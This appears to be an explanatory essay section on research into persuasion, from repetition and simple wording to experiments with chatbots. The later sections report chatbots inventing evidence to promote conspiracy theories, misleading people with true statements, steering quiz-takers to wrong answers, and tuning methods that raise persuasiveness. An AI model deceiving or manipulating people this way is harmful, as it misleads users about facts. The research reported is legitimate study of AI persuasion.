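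These ratings are relevant to the doctrine of endlessly repeating a few points. By that measure, if a propagandist can show a reader 27 messages, using them all on one claim would raise its rating by 1.23 points, while using them on 27 different claims would raise each rating by 0.62. Spreading the messages out works better unless one claim matters far more than the others. This is only a rough guide, because it applies results for trivia to propaganda and assumes that the claims don't undermine each other.

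Repetition can also backfire when people notice it. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who put the statement that microcredits had reduced poverty into a newspaper interview one, three, five or seven times. Repetition directly made the statement more believable, but it also lowered belief by making readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them. Paying attention to accuracy also weakens the effect of repetition. People who judged whether statements were true when they first saw them were later less affected by repetition than people who only judged how easy the statements were to understand.

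It is also unclear whether a higher rating amounts to a belief, a question Mikell and Powell (2022) raise in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* Someone whose rating of a claim about where the zipper was invented rises from 3.6 to 4.3 has probably not formed an opinion they would defend or act on.

### When people know better

Repeating a false statement can make it seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. Psychologists had long assumed otherwise, but Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found the effect with claims such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth. Later experiments found some effect even for "The earth is a perfect square."

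Fazio and colleagues concluded that the feeling of ease can come first and stop people from consulting what they know. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this. It compares two accounts of how someone judges a statement, both of which use the same three probabilities. K is the chance that the person retrieves the right answer from memory, F is the chance that ease leads them to answer "true", and G is the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. For a false statement, the chance of answering "true" is

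- F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G if ease comes first
- (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G] if knowledge comes first

Suppose someone has a 90% chance of knowing that a statement is false (K = 0.9) and a 50% chance of answering "true" when guessing (G = 0.5). Repetition raises the chance that they rely on ease (F) from 10% to 30%. If ease comes first, the chance of wrongly answering "true" rises from 14.5% to 33.5%. If knowledge comes first, it rises only from 5.5% to 6.5%. The accounts' predictions therefore differ most for statements that people firmly know to be false.

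After the researchers corrected a flaw in the knowledge-first model, the earlier data couldn't show which of the two accounts was right. They then ran two new experiments with 324 people to tell them apart, and the results favoured the knowledge-first account. Knowledge may therefore protect people more than the 2015 paper's title suggests, if they have it and can recall it in time. This protection is of little help in politics, where few voters know facts such as the size of Britain's net contribution to the EU.

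### Many claims, many sources and cheap text

Modern propaganda doesn't always keep to a few points. In 2016 Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews of RAND, an American research organisation, described Russian propaganda as a "firehose of falsehood". It put out a great deal of material through many channels, quickly and repetitively, with no commitment to truth or even consistency. Vladimir Putin, for example, first denied that the unmarked soldiers in Crimea were Russian and later admitted they were.

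Paul and Matthews argued that this could work because people tend to trust a claim that seems to come from several sources, and because the first version of a story is hard to correct. A propagandist who doesn't have to check anything therefore has an advantage, since he can publish first. They based these arguments mostly on psychology experiments and did not measure how many people the Russian campaign had persuaded. Their account fits the flattening curve better than Hitler's doctrine does, since a second source for a new story may do more to persuade people than a thirtieth repetition of an old one. Contradictions should still make propaganda less persuasive, at least to people who notice them.

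Computers could mass-copy messages long before chatbots existed, but identical posts are easy to spot. A language model can easily rewrite one claim in a thousand ways, for different audiences and in different languages. If readers don't recognise the repetition, they have less reason to be suspicious. However, the 0.53 figure comes from word-for-word repetition, so it may not hold when the claim is reworded each time.

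*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Using AI to write articles increased the site's output, which also came to cover a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

Operators also use AI to imitate a crowd. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably from China, that used its models to write social media posts and then the comments replying to them. This makes a message seem to come from many sources, which Paul and Matthews thought was persuasive. But Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said that the operations in the report had generally not gained more engagement by using AI. Repetition can only affect people who see the message, and producing text easily doesn't give operators the captive audience that the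 Nazis gained when they took over German radio.

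## Tests of simple wording and simple explanations

Unless the audience is captive, a persuader first has to get noticed, and easy wording seems to help a little with that. Its effects on what people believe and how they vote are less consistent, partly because studies often defined "simple" differently.

### Clicks on headlines

News sites often write several headlines for one article, show each to a random share of visitors and keep the one that gets the most clicks. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, analysed 7,371 of these tests from the *Washington Post* and 22,664 from Upworthy, a site that specialised in uplifting stories. All the headlines in a test led to the same article, so the truth or quality of the article can't explain why one headline beat another.

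They scored each headline on a simplicity index that combined how common its words were, how short its words and sentences were, how informal its style was, and how many characters it had. They then compared the simplest and most complex headlines in each test. Larger differences in simplicity went with larger differences in clicks, but the correlation was only 0.055 at the *Post* and 0.022 at Upworthy. Squaring these correlations shows that simplicity accounted for about 0.3% and 0.05% of the variation in click differences. Rogers himself said in The Journalist's Resource that "the effect is not gigantic".

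A tiny effect can still matter to a large site. The *Post* had about 70 million visitors a month. Shulman and colleagues calculate that if each visitor read three stories, raising the click rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would bring more than 200,000 extra readers. A similarly small effect could matter to a campaign that places millions of adverts.

The Upworthy result is also fragile. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, studied 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive. Reading ease had no significant effect once they accounted for length, emotional words and other features, although they had predicted that easier headlines would do worse. Headlines with negative words did better. Using all the features together, they could pick the winner 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two teams' results don't flatly contradict each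 other, because Shulman's index includes how common the words are, which Gligorić and colleagues didn't test.

Headline length made no clear difference at the *Post*, and longer headlines got more clicks at Upworthy. So if simplicity helped, it was through easy words and an informal style rather than brevity.

To find out why readers prefer simple headlines, Shulman and colleagues showed 524 people ten headlines and asked which they would read. Some of the ten were target headlines, which half the participants saw in a simple version and half in a complex one. Among those who made a choice, 69% picked a target headline when the targets were simple and 44% when they were complex. A few minutes later, participants judged whether three-word phrases had appeared in the headlines. Those who had seen the simple versions scored 0.55 standard deviations higher.

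The researchers conclude that readers skip complex headlines and focus on simple ones. That is plausible, but a memory test can't fully separate attention from ease of remembering. Readers may remember a familiar phrase better than an unfamiliar one even if they looked at both for equally long.

The team then gave the same task to 249 professional writers, many of them current or former journalists. The writers showed no preference for simple headlines and remembered simple and complex ones about equally well. They also recognised more phrases than the general public had, which suggests they read everything. They did no better than chance at guessing which of two real *Post* headlines had won.

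One possible reason is that the writers were more motivated to read carefully than people earning $2 for a survey. They had signed up for a webinar on effective writing and knew that the presenter would discuss the results. Shulman and colleagues doubt that motivation explains everything, because motivated writers should also have been good at guessing the winners. But reading carefully doesn't help people know what careless readers like, and may even make it harder to imagine.

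### One cause or two

People can choose a headline without believing it. Psychologists who study whether simplicity affects belief have mostly looked at explanations, and they usually measure simplicity by the number of causes, not by the wording. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose sick aliens. Each alien had two symptoms. One disease could have caused both, or two other diseases could have each caused one. Because the patients were aliens, participants had no existing opinions about their health.

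Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of aliens have the disease that causes both symptoms, 30% have the second disease, and 30% have the third. If catching the second doesn't affect the chance of catching the third, then 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of aliens have both. The two-disease diagnosis is therefore 1.8 times as likely as the simple one. Lombrozo found that people given problems like this needed disproportionately strong evidence to give up the single cause.

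She thinks people treat simplicity as a reason to believe an explanation. For example, someone might assume, before seeing any figures, that one disease is three times as likely as two. The figures favour two diseases by 1.8 to 1, but combined with that assumption, they favour one disease by 3 to 1.8. This person would choose two diseases only if the figures favoured them by more than 3 to 1.

People who settled on a simple but unlikely diagnosis also went on to overestimate how common that disease was. However, in Lombrozo's last experiment, people overcame their preference for simplicity when the information about probability clearly supported the complex explanation. In the example above, the reader has to multiply 30% by 30% to see that two diseases are more likely, and many people wouldn't think of doing that. A doctor who told them that 9 aliens in 100 have both diseases and 5 in 100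 have the single one might easily persuade them.

Of the research in this section, Lombrozo's comes closest to showing a simple wrong answer beating a correct complicated one, though nobody was arguing for either answer. Both answers used easy words, but they differed in the number of causes.

The preference for simple explanations can reverse when people judge real ones. Zemla and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, collected explanations from online sources, including a Reddit forum where people ask for answers that a five-year-old could follow. Readers thought explanations with more causes were better. The researchers suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

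In *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (2019), Johnson, Valenti and Keil offer a possible reconciliation of the two findings. They argue that people use simplicity to judge how likely the causes are to be present, and complexity to judge how well the causes would explain what happened. Unlike most causes in ordinary life, the alien diseases always produced their symptoms, so both diagnoses explained them perfectly and only the first judgement mattered.

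Suppose that, out of 100 towns similar to the one whose shops are closing, 50 raised parking charges and had no other problems, and 5 of those lost as many shops. Another 10 had higher parking charges, rising rents and no bus, and 8 of those lost as many. The explanation with three causes is then more probable, even though the three occur together less often than higher parking charges alone. A preference for several causes over one would lead to the right answer here.

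People may also expect an explanation to be about as complicated as the thing it explains, as Lim and Oppenheimer argue in *Explanatory Preferences for Complexity Matching* (2020). If so, a single cause might satisfy them as an explanation of a flat tyre but not of a financial crisis. All this makes it hard to predict which side a taste for simplicity would help in a political argument. The economic models of simple explanations discussed earlier avoid the problem by assuming that one group of voters never adds to its list of causes.

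### Simple manifestos and simple candidates

Political scientists have mostly returned to measuring words. Bischof and Senninger (2018), in *Simple politics for the people?*, studied 175 party manifestos from Austria and Germany between 1945 and 2013. They used LIX, a readability index that works well for German:

LIX = W/S + 100 × L/W

where W is the number of words, S is the number of sentences and L is the number of words with seven or more letters. A passage from the Austrian People's Party manifesto of 1983 averages 9 words a sentence, and 24% of its words are long, so it scores 33. A passage from the manifesto of Germany's Free Democrats in 1980 averages 35 words a sentence, with 39% long words, and scores 74. A score of about 40 is normal for German, and anything above 55 is very difficult. The average manifesto scored 54.7, which makes it slightly harder to read than Thomas Mann's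 *Death in Venice*.

Bischof and Senninger then compared voters' and experts' placements of each party on a left–right scale from 0 to 10. The placements were closer when the party's manifesto was simpler. Few voters read manifestos, but journalists do, and they may pass on clear sentences more readily.

The researchers say they can't show that simple wording caused the better placement. A party with an unusual position may be both easy to place and easy to describe in simple words. In one of the six versions of the analysis, which accounted for how extreme the parties were, the link was no longer statistically significant. Even if simple wording does help voters understand a party, it may not win their support, because someone who understands a party's pension policy may decide to vote against it.

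Bischof and Senninger suggested a randomised experiment that would vary the wording and keep the position constant. Kittel (2025), in *Let's talk populist?*, ran a similar experiment with 3,325 people in Germany between December 2020 and January 2021. Each respondent saw three pairs of fictional candidates and said which candidate in each pair they would vote for. Every candidate made a short statement about the worsening job market.

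The 16 statements varied in three ways. Each used simple or average language, and some spoke on behalf of "our citizens", which Kittel calls people-centrism. Each also blamed politicians, refugees, the rich or nobody for the problem. In one of the average-language versions, a candidate says of lost jobs that "it is the leaders who are responsible for the current situation", while the simple version is "The politicians are to blame."

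Simple language nearly always reduced a candidate's chance of being chosen. People-centrism helped a little. Blaming politicians worked best, regardless of respondents' ideology or populist attitudes. Kittel hadn't expected the result for language. She explains in her supplement that she had planned to focus on language complexity but changed the emphasis after finding that simple language had no effect or a negative one. She added the hypotheses about blame later, so the evidence for them is somewhat weaker than if she had specified them in advance.

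Kittel's "average" statements have a mean LIX score of 51, close to that of a party manifesto, while her simple ones score about 30, well below normal. Voters who rejected the simple version may have disliked its string of very short sentences. They might have welcomed something in between, and a test of only two levels cannot rule out that an intermediate level would work best.

The simple statements were also shorter. In English translation, one that blames politicians has 44 words, while the harder version has 81. The candidate accuses politicians of having become more short-sighted in the harder version and of caring only about themselves in the simple one. So the experiment changed the length and some of the content along with the difficulty of the language. Voters may have rated candidates who used simple language lower partly because they gave less detail.

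The results for blame are relevant to a different kind of simplicity, giving voters a single culprit. Blaming politicians helped candidates, while using easy words in the same experiment hurt them. This is only weak evidence for single-cause explanations, because no candidate offered several causes and the alternative was to name no culprit. Blaming politicians also worked better than blaming refugees or the rich, so the choice of culprit mattered.

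### Do populists speak more simply?

Donald Trump won the presidency with short words, but Bischof points out in *Speaking in laymans terms populism and simple language* (Populism Observer, 2017) that his policies, such as building a wall to stop migration, were often simple too. Bischof and Senninger's index measures only the style of the language.

Parties that used more populist vocabulary in their manifestos also wrote more simply, but this vocabulary alone accounted for less than 3% of the variation in complexity. The pattern is clearer in the history of Austria's Freedom Party, whose manifestos became more populist and easier to read after Jörg Haider became its leader in 1986.

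In speeches, however, right-wing populists do not always use simpler language than their opponents. McDonnell and Ondelli (2020), in *The Language of Right-Wing Populist Leaders*, compared Trump and three European populists with their main opponents, using about a million words of speeches. In an article for Griffith University, they report that Trump's 2016 campaign speeches were at a US sixth-grade reading level and Hillary Clinton's were at a seventh-grade level. In Italy, Matteo Salvini's language was simpler than his rivals' on only one measure. In France, Marine Le Pen's language was consistently more complex than Emmanuel Macron's.

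Nigel Farage, who led UKIP, averaged 24.6 words a sentence, compared with 15.5 for David Cameron and 14.0 for Ed Miliband, then the Labour leader. The common Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a text requires, adds 0.39 of a grade for every extra word per sentence. Farage's longer sentences alone would put him about four grades above Miliband, yet few people would say Farage was harder to understand. McDonnell and Ondelli suggest that his long, rambling sentences made him sound like a man holding court in a pub.

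That example shows a weakness of readability formulas when applied to speech. A speaker can join several plain statements with "and", and the formula will treat the result as one difficult sentence. The score also depends on where the transcriber put the full stops.

A much larger study, *Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate* (Schoonvelde, Brosius and colleagues, 2019), did find a difference between political camps. Across 381,609 speeches from several European countries, politicians from culturally liberal parties used more complex language than those from culturally conservative ones. Economic views made no consistent difference. This is compatible with McDonnell and Ondelli's results, because Farage and Le Pen could be exceptions to the general tendency. Neither study measured whether the simpler speakers won more votes.

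In *Does Complex or Simple Rhetoric Win Elections?*, Conway and colleagues (2012) studied electoral success directly, but they measured integrative complexity rather than complexity of wording. Integrative complexity is high when a speaker recognises several points of view and connects them. A candidate could do this in very easy words: "My opponent is right that this tax hurts shops. It also pays for the buses that bring the shoppers." In the Democratic primary debates before the 2004 presidential election, the candidates who did best tended to show less integrative complexity as the contest went on. This may have helped them win, but candidates who are ahead may also become less complex because they no longer need to engage with what rivals say.

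### Skimming and careful reading

The headline tests and Kittel's experiment both varied wording but got opposite results. The way people were reading may explain part of the difference. A visitor to a news site glances at a page of headlines and clicks on one or none, so people skip a headline that takes effort before they have thought about it. Kittel gave her respondents only two statements and told them to read both carefully. The professional writers in Shulman's study also seem to have read everything, and they had no preference for simple headlines.

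Careful reading can explain why simple wording would stop helping, but not why it would do harm. The harm probably has to do with voters judging a person. Someone who clicks on a headline loses a few seconds if the article is bad, while a voter is choosing who will govern and may take very short sentences as a sign that the candidate has little to say or is talking down to them. Kittel's experiment didn't test this explanation. If it is right, simple wording should do less harm when the speaker has already shown that they know the subject.

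A chatbot's situation is closer to Kittel's than to a news site's, because someone already in a conversation usually reads what the chatbot writes, and it doesn't have to compete with nine other headlines. It can use easy words and still go into detail, as chatbots do in the long corrections of false beliefs that researchers have tested. None of the studies of wording compared short and long answers in equally plain language, so they don't show whether the extra detail would make a chatbot more persuasive.

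## Chatbots arguing for and against false beliefs

Experiments on conspiracy theories come close to making that comparison. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret plan of powerful people, so it often blames a single culprit for a complicated event. Psychologists long doubted that a short conversation, especially one based on evidence, could change believers' minds. They thought that believers distrusted official sources, explained away contrary evidence, or held the belief to fit in with a group. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier corrections had failed because their evidence wasn't compelling or specific enough.

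### Talking believers out of a theory

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. A language model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A chatbot that had received the participant's reasons then argued against the theory, and the participant rated the statement again. Someone who thought the moon landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave would get an answer about the flag, which a general fact-check might not mention.

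Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. People who talked with the chatbot about something unrelated hardly changed their minds.

In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the same team tried to find out why this worked. They repeated the conversation with 333 believers, whose average rating fell from 80.5 to 69.6. They also ran several variants with about 130 believers each, changing one feature of the conversation each time.

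| What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| The chatbot aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The chatbot kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The chatbot used no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last variant differed reliably from the original. In that variant, the chatbot still told people their theory was false but relied much more on stories and metaphors. Some of the 3.8-point drop would probably have happened without any argument, because in a second experiment people who chatted about subjects such as cats and dogs lowered their ratings by 1.4 points.

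The groups were too small for the researchers to reliably detect a gap of less than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the original effect, so a friendly tone or an appearance of neutrality may still help a little. But the results make it unlikely that either is essential.

These falls sound larger in standard deviations than in points because the researchers kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or more, which bunched the first ratings together. The second ratings were more spread out. A fall of 10.9 points is 0.70 standard deviations using the spread before the conversation and 0.44 using the spread afterwards. The researchers used the average of the two spreads, which gives 0.54. The 2024 experiments produced effects of 0.79 and 1.15, compared with 0.36 for opinions about a basic income, but this doesn't show that conspiracy beliefs are two or three times as easy to change.

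Most believers also still believed after the chat. In the second experiment, which used a newer model, average belief fell by 14.6 points. Of those who had started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% among people who chatted about something unrelated.

### Short and long corrections

Psychologists once advised fact-checkers to keep corrections short, on the theory that a simple myth is easier to accept than a long rebuttal and that too many counterarguments could backfire. The chatbot's ordinary conversations still reduced belief, even though they were far longer than this advice recommended, averaging 1,226 words and 26 factual claims.

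The variant with short replies used 588 words and about 18 claims. After the researchers adjusted for people's starting beliefs, it reduced belief by 2.7 points more than the original, with an uncertainty range from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. So brevity may have helped slightly and probably did little harm. The shorter replies contained about three claims per hundred words instead of two, which may be why they worked so well.

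This is only a partial test of the old advice, since 18 claims is still far more than a slogan would contain, and nobody in the experiment received a correction of one or two sentences. In the second experiment, one group read a single message tailored to their reasons and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. Subtracting the control group's 1.4-point drop leaves 10.4, compared with 13.2 for the full conversation, so one message achieved about 79% of the effect. The true share could be anywhere from 58% to slightly over 100%.

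People changed their minds much more when they received relevant facts than when they received stories. Even people with little trust in AI changed their minds. Pooling three experiments, Costello and colleagues estimated an effect of 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. These results look like rational persuasion, but they would look the same if people responded to anything that resembled evidence, whether or not it was true. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to test a chatbot that argues for something false.

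### Talking people into a theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Half of them, chosen at random, then talked with a chatbot that argued against the theory, and the other half with one that argued for it. Because everyone started near the middle of the belief scale, belief had about as much room to rise as to fall. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

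One participant, for example, was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The chatbot agreed and invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After the researchers revealed the deception and a second conversation rebutted the false claims, it dropped to 10%.

Few people moved that far, but the averages were large in both directions.

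| Chatbot | Fall in belief when arguing against the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

When the chatbots were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, which was the most precise, falsehood had a 1.5-point advantage, with an uncertainty range from a 4-point advantage for falsehood to a 1-point advantage for truth. Claude did better arguing for the theories, while Gemini did better arguing against them. The average effect across the three newer models in the table was about 20 points in either direction.

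Standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories nearly as readily as the version without safeguards, arguing for them in 97% of the conversations. About 23% of its checkable claims for the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them. Readers have little chance of spotting the false claims during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar problem in politics, where methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

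In the first experiment, participants preferred the misleading chatbot. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the honest chatbot, and said it gave them more new information. It may have had an easier job, because participants had picked theories they half believed and the honest chatbot had to tell them they were wrong. The misleading chatbot could also offer surprising information, whereas many people already know the official account.

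### What changes when the chatbot has to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This hardly affected its ability to argue against conspiracy theories, but when it argued for them, belief rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9.

Part of the drop came from the chatbot not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, it argued for the theory and raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of the effect it had when it could lie.

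Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the failures to comply, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. Weaker arguments account for 4.3 points of the drop (from 11.9 to 7.6), and failures to comply account for 3 (from 7.6 to 4.6). This split is rough because the theories that the chatbot still promoted may have been easier to defend, in which case having to be accurate reduced its persuasiveness by more than 4.3 points. When the researchers compared only theories that the chatbot was willing to promote, truth had an advantage of 3.1 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 6.1.

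The remaining effect suggests that fact-checking each claim would not be enough. In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of what the chatbot wrote in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. For example, a chatbot might truthfully say that the CIA secretly gave people LSD in the 1950s, and leave the reader to conclude that the government is spraying them from aeroplanes today. This is manipulation by the definitions used earlier, because it misrepresents the facts as a whole even though each one is correct.

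Making more false claims didn't clearly make a chatbot more convincing. When promoting theories, Gemini made false claims 89% of the time and Claude 41% of the time, yet Claude raised belief more. This is only weak evidence, because there were so few models and Gemini also refused more often.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from the other models, although the researchers gave it the same permission to invent evidence. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and declined to take part in another 15.6%. As a result, belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So a developer can train a model to favour the truth even when the user doesn't tell it to.

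### Large changes, corrections and sharing

The averages don't show that the truth produced large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading chatbot persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it (a move from 55 to 68, for example), while the honest one persuaded a smaller number to drop it altogether (a move from 55 to 10).

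The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the researchers admitted the deception and a second conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than at the start. This is encouraging, but the conditions favored the correction. It came within minutes, it answered exactly the claims that the person had just read, and the researchers confessed to the deception, which propagandists don't do.

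The clearest advantage for truth appeared when participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot had argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which was not statistically significant. Belief had moved by similar amounts in both directions, so it does not explain the difference. People may worry more about their reputation when they repeat something that could turn out to be false. For ethical reasons, nobody published a post, so the results measure only stated intentions.

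### Steering people to right and wrong answers

People may have little at stake when they rate a conspiracy theory for a researcher. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions about trivia, common illusions and future events. Some of the 888 quiz-takers worked alone. The others discussed each question with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. The persuader argued for the right answer on a random half of the questions and for the wrong answer on the rest. Human persuaders earned extra money when they succeeded.

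When Claude argued for an answer, quiz-takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. Claude was more persuasive than the humans for both right and wrong answers, and the gap was larger for wrong ones.

| Who was persuading | Correct answers when steered right | Correct answers when steered wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| A paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
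| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Whether truth had an advantage here depends on the measure. In percentage points, deception had a slightly larger effect, since Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when it was deceptive. But people working alone already got 70% right, so accuracy could rise by only 30 points and could fall by 70. Relative to those limits, truthful persuasion had almost twice the effect, closing 41% of the gap to a perfect score, while 22% of the correct answers were lost to deceptive persuasion. Measured by odds, the two were about equally strong. People working alone gave 2.4 right answers for every wrong one, and truthful persuasion roughly doubled that ratio while deceptive persuasion roughly halved it.

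The last comparison seems the fairest, because it accounts for how hard it is to raise a score that is already high. Its result also matches those of the conspiracy experiments in which the chatbots could lie. None of these figures is evidence that truth or falsehood has a large built-in advantage.

A second model, DeepSeek v3, lowered people's accuracy by 17.5 points when steering them to wrong answers and raised it by 8.3 points when steering them to right ones, from a starting point of 75%. It was better than the paid humans at misleading people, but no better at steering them to right answers. The comparison with humans is weaker here because they had taken part in the earlier experiment.

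The quiz doesn't support the idea that the simplest argument wins. Claude averaged 70 words per question and wrote at a US eighth-grade level, while the humans averaged 14 words at a level between third and fourth grade. Eighth-grade writing is still fairly easy to read, so Claude's advantage is better evidence for saying more than for using difficult words.

Length may not be the explanation, though. When Liu and colleagues analysed several features of the language together, the use of words such as "completely" and "definitely" predicted success, but the number of words no longer clearly did. People may take confidence as a sign of knowledge, which is useful with a friend who hesitates when unsure but can mislead them when a chatbot sounds certain while arguing for the wrong answer. The researchers didn't vary confidence at random, so some other feature of Claude's writing that accompanies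 it could explain the result.

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Its success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with right answers showed no clear decline. The human persuaders stayed about equally persuasive throughout. Quiz-takers seem to have become warier after noticing that Claude was arguing for a wrong answer. They followed its advice 72.6% of the time before they had first stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while it argued for the wrong one, and 60.5% of the time afterward. But they could notice this only on questions where they already knew the answer fairly well, and on most political questions people have much less to check a chatbot against.

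## Why chatbots out-persuade people: the British experiments

The largest experiments on persuasive AI dealt with political opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran them with university colleagues in two projects. The first compared chatbots with one another to find what makes some more persuasive, and the second compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders.

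For the first project, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from British adults. In each conversation, one of 19 language models argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. The conversation itself seems to have helped persuade them. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, while talking with the same model moved them by about 9.

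### Tuning, instructions, size and personal data

The researchers tuned chatbots for persuasion in two ways. First, they trained a model further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations so that it would imitate them. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

For the second method, Hackenburg and colleagues used the reward model described earlier to pick the most promising of 12 drafts at each turn, or of 20 in the last experiment. Suppose a man opposes a new reservoir because it will raise his water bill. One draft tells him about a farmer ruined by drought, another asks him what he pays now, and a third gives three figures on what water shortages cost households. If the predicted gains are 5, 4 and 8 points, he sees only the third draft. Because this method doesn't change the chatbot itself, it also works on commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

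| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, with open models that anyone can download | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

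The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, level with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the safeguards that large companies add. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that selecting among them made little difference.

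How a company trains a model can matter more than the model's size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers would expect a slightly smaller gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed.

Personal data made the least difference, despite years of worry about campaigns that target each voter separately. Some chatbots received the person's first rating and the reasons for it. Others were trained on details such as age, ideology and party, or selected using them. Every version gained less than one point. However, a chatbot without this data can still respond to what the person types, so the comparison shows only what the data adds to an ordinary conversation.

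An American project also found little benefit from tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 3,681 people. GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on politics in schools. Some participants read a general message, and others read one written for their traits and beliefs. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which the chatbot either argued directly or tried to draw out their own reasons for changing their mind. Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the general message. The experiments couldn't reliably detect differences below about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a gain from tailoring as small as the British one.

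Argyle and colleagues' American experiments should have detected a gain from conversation of about 3 points, which is what the British researchers found. The results may differ because the American messages and conversations made much the same arguments, while the British conversations had room for additional arguments. The weakest American results came from conversations in which the chatbot offered no arguments of its own.

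### Counting claims

Of the eight instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues assigned at random, the one to use facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by asking people about their views and experiences. Evidence had also done far more than stories and metaphors in the conspiracy experiments.

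To see whether the number of facts explained this, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (uncertainty range 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, a chatbot that makes 25 claims in a conversation should move opinions by 15 × 0.30 = 4.5 points more than one that makes 10. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o showed a gap at least this large, making more than 25 claims when told to use information and fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

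The 4.5-point figure is predicted from a correlation, which doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomised the instruction, not the number of claims. A chatbot told to use facts may also write longer and better organised replies, and any of these changes could have persuaded people. The correlation is also uncertain because there were only eight instructions to compare. The estimate is 0.77, with a range from 0.09 to 0.99.

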